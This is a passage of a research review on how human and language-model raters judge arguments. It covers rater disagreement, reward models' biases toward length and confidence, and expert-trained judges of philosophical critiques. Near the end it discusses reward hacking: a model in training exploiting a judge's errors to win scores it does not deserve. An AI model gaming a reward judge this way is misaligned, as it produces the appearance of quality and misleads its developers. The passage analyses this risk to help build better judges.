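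Published datasets can look much better because their builders remove disagreement first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2 (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024). Each MultiPref pair has four ratings, two from crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant field (*ResponseRank*, 2025). At least two people reviewed every HelpSteer2 rating (*HelpSteer2*, 2024). For its successor, Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five ratings per pair and kept the three that agreed most (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). The table gives weighted kappas, which count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

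| Dataset | Ratings included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | All | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | All | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | Before review | 0.47 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores | After review | 0.71 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three closest, without large disagreements | 0.89 |

The last figure is weak evidence of how well the raters agreed. They chose from six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if the three closest ratings were still more than two points apart. If three raters chose at random, only 28% of pairs would pass this filter, but the weighted kappa on those pairs would be 0.83. The actual raters surely did better than random, but we can't tell how much better without knowing how many pairs the filter removed.

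### Can a reward model tell when opinion is divided?

When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a reward model could at least give the two similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on pairs where raters had chosen different winners, leaving out those with only slight preferences. Such pairs made up about 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They measured how often the gap between the two scores was smaller on a randomly chosen divided pair than on a randomly chosen pair where raters agreed, which would happen half the time by chance.

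Standard reward models trained on majority labels did no better than guessing, succeeding 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2. Two much larger public reward models also failed to beat guessing, at 49% and 40% on MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict both the average and the spread of each answer's score. It succeeded 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and predicted raters' choices as well as the standard models did. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached 65% on HelpSteer2. So a reward model can learn something about where people disagree, but not yet enough for a developer to rely on it.

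Zhang and colleagues also sorted samples of the disagreements by cause. The amount of detail in the answers played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while mistakes in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference, not from rater error. But they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Their conclusion also carries over poorly to arguments, because thinking an argument is less sound because it is short is a mistake, whereas preferring a short answer about jewellery is a matter of taste.

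Conflicting opinions can also strengthen a style bias. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn surface features such as text format. This could happen because the opposing votes cancel out. Suppose half of the raters favour arguments for the death penalty and half favour arguments against it, but both halves like confident prose. The votes then favour neither side consistently, so the reward model learns the shared preference for confident prose instead.

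### Longer answers

The best-documented effect of preference training is on response length. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on three datasets: human choices between answers to open-ended questions, preferences inferred from upvotes on a technical forum, and machine-generated preferences.

| | Human choices | Forum upvotes | Machine-generated |
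|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the gain in reward not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To get the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. When the model was trained on human choices, scores barely improved among answers of similar length. Almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

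They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Language models acting as raters preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. These simulated raters may also have favored longer answers, and some of the extra words may have been useful. Even so, training with the full reward model did little better than training with a formula based only on length.

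The raters had only a weak preference for longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choices slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. A reward model can therefore exaggerate a small bias in the ratings, probably because length is much easier to detect than quality.

Some newer reward models have the opposite problem and are biased against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school mathematics questions, and then made the right answers much longer. An older reward model became more likely to choose the right answer. Several recent ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, became less likely to do so and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one.

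### Less expressed doubt

Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers judged cautious answers more harshly than assertive ones, and trained models show a matching pattern. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA 2 from before and after preference training. The models expressed doubt more often than certainty before the training, and certainty more often than doubt after it.

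The same study looked for the cause in four preference datasets and in a reward model trained on them. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked doubt more than they liked certainty. These small differences became large ones in the reward model's scores, which averaged 4.03 for plain openings such as "The answer is", 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. This comparison is somewhat artificial because the researchers scored only the opening words, without an answer. Hedged texts in the datasets may also have been worse in other ways.

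In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer that differed only in an added confidence rating, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models favoured the more confident copy whether the answer was good or bad. Models that had been through preference training also gave mostly high ratings when asked to rate their own confidence.

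It is less clear that this training made stated confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Leng and colleagues say it did, but their results are mixed. When Llama-3-8B answered directly, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy shrank on four of six tests. Accuracy rose on all four, so any increase in the model's confidence may have been justified.

The bias persists in five recent reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. A model trained on such scores would learn to drop its caveats even when it is likely to be wrong.

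### Experts, rubrics and checkable answers

By 2026, developers had several alternatives to asking crowd workers to pick the better answer, and they often hired specialists. HelpSteer3-Preference, which involved more than 6,400 people, required a relevant degree for science questions and software work experience for coding questions. Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest language models.

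Rewarding answers that a program can check removes the raters' biases, but it doesn't teach a model to express doubt. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with prompts that stated how many points a wrong answer would lose and allowed the models to decline to answer. They almost never declined, whatever the penalty. If a reward counts only right answers, a wrong guess scores the same as declining.

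Rubric-based rewards are meant for the cases in between. A language model scores an answer with a rubric, and the total becomes the reward. As with checklists for human raters, this works best when each criterion is easy to check. If the language model has to decide whether a reply to an objection succeeds, it is still judging the argument. Researchers have also used human preferences to train models to write rubrics, which could reintroduce the raters' biases.

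Checkable rewards can therefore score only part of an answer to an open question. A program can verify a calculation or a quotation in an argument about the death penalty, but it can't determine how much weight deterrence deserves. Rubrics can cover more, as long as someone can say in advance what a good argument must contain. Expert raters can judge the whole argument, but they make shared errors too. In Marcoci and colleagues' study, the experts, like the crowd, agreed among themselves more often than their accuracy could explain.

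### Correcting for random errors

If errors are random and their rate is known, a developer can correct for them during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version for direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With ε as the share of flipped labels,

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label as recorded) − ε × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

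The correction replaces an observed win rate p with (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε), where ε is the rate of random flips. With 20% random flips, 0.74 becomes 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90, the true rate. But if the developer applies the same correction to the biased raters, the sound argument's win rate falls from 43% to 38%. The correction assumes that all errors are random, so it strengthens the bias as if it were a real preference partly hidden by noise.

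Soft labels are a gentler option. If six of ten raters choose argument A, the training target is 0.6 instead of a plain win for A. Zhang and colleagues tested an equivalent method by training standard reward models on every individual rating. On MultiPref, the scores became less extreme, but the model's accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8%, and it was still no better than chance at identifying pairs that divided raters. The model that did better also used ties and how strongly raters preferred an answer. Soft labels stop a narrow majority from being treated as unanimous, but if 57% of raters choose the wrong argument, the model is still trained to prefer it.

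### Modelling each rater

Developers could instead predict each rater's choices separately. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which, on subjective tasks, models that kept individual annotators' perspectives could outperform models trained on majority votes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for going further and training models on personal preferences, partly because an averaged reward can't distinguish an answer everyone finds acceptable from one that divides people.

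Whether this is a good idea depends on what the disagreement is about. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend resolving disagreement when a task has one observable answer and keeping it when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Raters disagree about arguments both because their values differ and because they make plain mistakes. A model that learned each user's taste in arguments would therefore also learn to give them fallacies they like.

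Separating one rater's standards from those of others is also hard in practice, because many raters must judge the same items. HelpSteer2 had about 1,000 annotators, and any two of them rarely rated the same samples.

### Matching arguments for style

Pairing arguments that are equally hedged, confident or long deals with shared bias more directly. In the invented example, the penalty for hedging disappears if both arguments are hedged. Raters then prefer the sound one in 62% of comparisons, and adding raters improves the results instead of worsening them.

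The evidence from real data is less encouraging. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. On the human choices, this removed the correlation between the reward model's scores and length, but the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some loss was to be expected, because the raters did favour length a little, but the result also suggests that the model had learned little besides length. On the machine-generated preferences, balancing only reduced the correlation with length from 0.67 to 0.62.

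Leng and colleagues used pairs of answers that differ only in stated confidence to train the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters had chosen and low confidence on answers they had rejected. When Llama-3-8B answered commonsense questions directly, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy fell from 17 to 12 percentage points. The model had become less overconfident in general, but its confidence was not a better guide to which answers were right. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell slightly, from 58% to 56%.

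This method also relies on the raters having chosen the better answer. If they preferred an unsound argument, the method teaches the model to state that argument with more confidence. For arguments, a developer would do better to start with pairs in which one argument has a known flaw, then write a hedged and a confident version of each argument. The sound argument should be preferred in all four combinations of style. Because some reward models have overcorrected for length, the developer should also check that the new reward model doesn't reward hedging for its own sake.

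### Giving better raters more weight

If raters' errors are independent, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the rater is right. This is 1.07 for Marcoci and colleagues' experts, who were right 74.4% of the time, and 0.50 for their crowd workers, who were right 62.2% of the time. An expert's vote should therefore count about twice as much as a crowd worker's when a developer combines them. But two crowd workers can't replace an expert, because they often disagree and their votes cancel out. Matching one expert's accuracy takes a majority vote among about seven crowd workers with independent errors. If crowd workers tend to make the same errors, adding more of them may not be enough.

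Researchers usually don't know how often a rater is right, so they use agreement or consistency instead. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers who agreed less did not help. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) took data on harmful content and removed the raters who gave inconsistent answers. The majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The choice of raters clearly matters, but these figures don't show the new verdicts were better, since removing raters at random would also change some close votes.

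Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can be consistent and still judge the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence in which the researchers aimed for agreement above all. They achieved high agreement with detailed rules, but those rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Weights for raters of arguments should instead come from test pairs with a known flaw.

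## Do language-model judges do better?

Language-model judges are far more consistent than lay raters, but not necessarily accurate. On philosophical critiques that experts had rated carefully, the best models of August 2026 still disagreed with the experts more than the experts disagreed with one another. It is less clear whether models judge arguments better than lay raters do, because the one study that seems to compare lay raters, experts and models on the same arguments used models from 2023.

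### A model that agrees with itself

Besides collecting scores from students, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had two language models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, score the debate-portal arguments. They ran each prompt at least three times and treated the runs as separate raters. Alpha between runs of PaLM 2 was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.40 among the experts and 0.37 among the students.

These figures aren't comparable, because two experts reading an argument separately can make different mistakes, while two runs of one model use the same weights and prompt and so mostly make the same ones. A model that always gave the longer argument a higher score would also have an alpha near 1. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues acknowledge they hadn't shown that repeated runs can stand in for different annotators.

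PaLM 2's consistency also depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked for an explanation of the score, alpha between runs fell to 0.76–0.78, probably because the explanations varied slightly from run to run. Alpha was also only 0.77 between PaLM 2's scores using the experts' definitions and its scores using the students' simpler ones. Developers testing a judge's stability should therefore reword the prompt as well as repeat it.

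The models agreed less with people than with themselves. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues measured agreement with people only on arguments where all three human raters had given the same score. For the experts, that left between 53 and 136 of the 304 arguments, depending on the criterion, and these were probably the easiest to judge. Even so, the highest alpha on any criterion was 0.71. GPT-3.5 disagreed systematically with the experts on whether the premises were sufficient and whether the argument rebutted objections.

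Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also suggest using models as additional annotators, because adding five PaLM 2 runs to the three experts raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.50. But adding a single run had lowered it to 0.37. The later increase came largely from the runs agreeing with one another. Suppose five identical runs had no agreement at all with the experts. The eight raters would form 28 pairs: 3 pairs of experts, 10 pairs of runs and 15 mixed pairs. Average agreement would be about

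(3 × 0.40 + 10 × 1 + 15 × 0) / 28 = 0.40

so these useless ratings would leave alpha where it was. Ten such runs would raise it to 0.59.

### Twelve models and one crowd

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The models judged 13,952 pairs of arguments from Webis-ArgQuality-20, the corpus in which crowd workers had compared arguments for logic, style and usefulness in a debate. The models compared the arguments on the same three qualities and could call a tie. Ocampo and colleagues then used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into a ranking, which they compared with the crowd's.

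They tried three prompts. One contained only the question, and another added three examples from the same topic with the crowd's answers. The third added instructions to think through narrower criteria, such as whether the premises were acceptable and relevant, but to output only the final answer. This is a weak test of reasoning, since the model couldn't write any reasoning down. No prompt worked best for all models.

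| Judge | Matched the crowd's choice | Correlation with the crowd's ranking | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, with examples | 52.9% | 0.48 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, question only | 50.8% | 0.47 | 91% |
| Mistral-22B, question only | 42.9% | −0.09 | 49% |
| Mistral-7B, question only | 26.9% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.12 | – |
| Random answers | 35.8% | −0.01 | – |

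Mistral-7B gave the same answers in every run and matched the crowd less often than random answers did. Its ranking was still somewhat related to the crowd's, so it may have labeled too many pairs as ties. Several other small models also gave identical answers in every run on all 13,952 pairs. Ocampo and colleagues used a setting that normally makes answers vary, so the runs may not have been fully independent.

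The study reports a kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, which would be higher than any kappa for crowd workers on such pairs. But it also reports a kappa of 0.29 for random answers and about 0.43 for always answering "A", and both would be close to zero by the usual formula. If Llama-70B chose each of the three answers about as often as the crowd did, its kappa by the usual formula would be about 0.22.

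This modest figure doesn't show that Llama-70B judges badly, because only one crowd worker compared each pair, and another worker might not have matched that vote any more often than the model did. The rankings are a fairer test, since each argument's position depends on about 22 votes. A correlation of 0.48 is well above chance, but it leaves most of the crowd's ranking unexplained. Most of the models were from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

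Llama-70B matched the crowd on 53% of pairs for each of the three questions. Ocampo and colleagues conclude that no dimension was harder to judge than the others. The model may also have made much the same overall judgment whichever word the question contained, since the prompt had no instruction to ignore the other dimensions.

### Models that share a leaning

If models made different mistakes, a developer could combine several of them. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that a varied group might outperform Llama-70B alone. But the scores of the two best models, Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, correlated at 0.83 with each other, and at only 0.47 and 0.46 with the crowd's. The average of their standardized scores would correlate with the crowd's at

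(0.47 + 0.46) / √(2 + 2 × 0.83) ≈ 0.49

which is hardly better than either model alone. If their departures from the crowd's scores had been independent, the average would have reached about 0.60. Some of what the two models share may be good judgment that the crowd's noisy scores fail to capture. Either way, their agreement with each other is poor evidence that they are right.

Models can also agree where experts are divided. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. All of them gave similar marks in the 12 uncontested cases. In the contested cases, the examiners split two to one. Twenty-two models marked in line with the majority, three fell in between, and one came close to the minority examiner. If a third of all examiners shared the minority view, a panel of 26 examiners would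 include about nine who held it. Three examiners are too few to establish that share, and the majority may have been right. But a developer who saw only the models' marks would not learn that the examiners disagreed.

### Scores on philosophical critiques

The dataset of rated conceptual arguments is a more demanding test than a crowd's quick votes. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had models rate the critiques with the same rubric. The table compares the best of these models, GPT-5, with other experts. It shows the average distance from Cooper's first ratings, so lower is better.

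| Second expert | Critiques both experts rated | Expert's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was further from Cooper than any of the three experts was. Part of the gap may come from how the model used the scale.

Cooper and colleagues therefore also measured errors in ranking pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model ranked a pair the wrong way round, its penalty was the difference between the two expert scores. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.1 thus added a penalty of 0.8, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 added only 0.02. If the model scored both critiques equally, it received half the penalty for reversing them. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Random answers should incur half of the maximum penalty,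 so GPT-5 incurred about 23% of the maximum.

A company's newer and larger models usually ranked critiques better than its older and smaller ones. General ability seems to have mattered more than any harm to judgment from training models to please users, a possibility Cooper and colleagues had considered.

"Thinking" modes, which let a model reason at length before it answers, made little difference. With thinking on, the penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 but rose from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both changes are within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. The models also wrote out some reasoning with thinking off, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning is useless.

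Claude Opus 4 made one of its largest errors on the critique that mistook a statement about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs for a moral claim. The experts scored this critique at or near 0, but the model gave it 0.9. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the premise describes a belief and is "grammatically descriptive", which is why the critique fails. But it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" a moral claim and called the critique insightful. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few rated examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these errors.

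By August 2026, the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) reported that the best models were still well below that, though the researchers expected scores to start levelling off near the limit in about a year. Newer models may already have narrowed the gap.

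The score may also overstate the models' ability. In the original dataset, the long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong, and model-written ones were disproportionately weak. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could do well just by noticing such differences.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a model's judgment by training it on these ratings. The researchers asked Qwen 3.6-27B for a score from 0 to 9 with no written reasoning. They averaged all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than sampling one. For example, if the model gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 3, its score is 6.

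This method gives the same score every time, and it lets researchers train on experts' scores without having experts write out their reasoning. The training rewarded the model for putting most of its probability near the expert's score, so it penalized small misses only lightly. The researchers split the data five ways and each time tested the judge on critiques it hadn't seen in training. In all five splits, the trained judge ranked these critiques better than the untrained model did, and it closed about half the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8.

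Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050 when it could reason and 0.065 when it couldn't. Thinking helped the 2025 models less, but those models could write out some reasoning even with thinking off.

Most of the trained judge's improvement came from rejecting bad critiques. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Very weak critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or higher before training | Scored 0.9 or higher after training |
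|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model overrated both model-written and human-written critiques. It gave very high scores to the model-written ones about three times as often, but even the human-written ones averaged 0.62 when the expert thought them nearly worthless. A judge could get the zeros in the last column by marking everything down, so they don't prove better judgment on their own. The lower ranking error is better evidence, because lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't change the order.

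Two things could explain the difference between 29% and 10%. The untrained model may have rewarded the fluent, confident style of model-written text. Or the dataset may make the problem look worse than it is, because its builders used judge models to select model-written critiques. They picked critiques that the judges disagreed on or rated highly, so the weak ones in the dataset tend to be ones that fool judges. The post describes this selection effect as fairly weak, since nobody chose the critiques to fool this particular model.

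The researchers tested the judge on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations to find out whether it had merely learned to mark down a certain style. The improvement held on the reworded critiques. The Mandarin results were mixed at first, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained model in two of the five test sets. They then trained a judge for longer for one of the five splits.

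| Ranking error in one test set | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After three passes through the data | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes, the judge did almost as well in Mandarin as in English, so it can't have relied mainly on English phrasing. It could still have relied on cues that survive translation, such as length or a confident tone. The post acknowledges the same limitation for rewording.

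A more revealing test would do the opposite, keeping the style of a good critique but breaking its reasoning. For example, researchers could redirect a correct objection from Aunt Dahlia's second premise to her first. A judge that follows the argument should then lower its score sharply.

The researchers suggest using such judges as reward models, but expect a major challenge from "reward hacking", in which a model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of reasoning better. The zeros in the table give little reassurance, because even if the true rate of serious overrating were 3%, a sample of 100 weak critiques would contain no cases about 5% of the time. If the rate were only 1%, a model that wrote 100 weak critiques and kept the highest-scoring one would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one that the judge seriously overrates, and training searches much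 more extensively than that.

### Do these judges share lay raters' tastes?

Developers train many language models partly on human preferences, so a model used as a judge could inherit lay raters' liking for long and confident answers. *STATe-of-Thoughts* notes that language-model judges favour long responses, and corrects for length in its own analysis. A tendency to penalise expressed doubt can carry over too, as shown by the reward models that gave correct answers lower scores for opening with a hedge.

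The evidence from the conceptual arguments is less clear. Rewording the human-written critiques hardly changed the scores the untrained Qwen model gave them. If the model had rewarded polished prose, the scores should have risen, at least if a language model did the rewording. This suggests that wording wasn't the main reason it overrated weak critiques. It may have given credit for plausible-sounding objections without checking whether they worked, as Claude Opus 4 did with Aunt Dahlia. Lay raters in a hurry can make the same mistake, but a developer can't fix it by removing confident words.

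A judge's verdicts don't show why it prefers an argument. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that judges can reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons, which makes them less dependable as training signals. They propose scoring a judge's reasons as well as its choices. A developer could check, for example, whether the judge identifies the step where an argument fails.

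### Whose ratings should a judge match?

A judge that reproduces lay ratings perfectly also reproduces the errors lay raters share. That is acceptable if the developer wants to predict what will persuade the public. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority of lay raters on 72% of 50 pairs about banning single-use plastics. Since two raters agreed only 56% of the time, an average rater could have matched the majority at most about 67% of the time. The model predicted the majority's choice about as well as an average rater, or slightly better, but the study doesn't show whether the majority chose the better argument.

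Expert ratings are a better standard for reasoning, but quick expert judgments are noisy too. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates judged which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance. Both graduates and the study's model judges rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest. The model judges consistently ranked GPT-4o's arguments last, but neither graduate put them last.

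This kind of noise can make a model look better than an expert. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing AI-written research reports, while two experts agreed only 58% of the time. Agreement between two experts is affected by the random errors of both, so a model with little random error can agree with each expert more often than they agree with one another, without detecting anything they missed. The result is encouraging, but it comes from ten pairs of reports, and the plausible range for the 68% is 54% to 80%.

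Careful expert ratings avoid much of this noise, but they usually come from very few people. A judge trained on the conceptual dataset, where most ratings are Cooper's, may learn her mistakes as well as her standards. A developer should also test the judge against other experts' ratings and on arguments with a known flaw.

Researchers could compare experts, models and lay raters with fairly little work. Up to six experts have already rated and discussed 52 critiques in the conceptual dataset, and models have rated them too, but lay raters haven't. Ten lay ratings of each critique would require 520 judgments, or 43 to 130 hours of work at the experts' usual pace of 5 to 15 minutes per critique.
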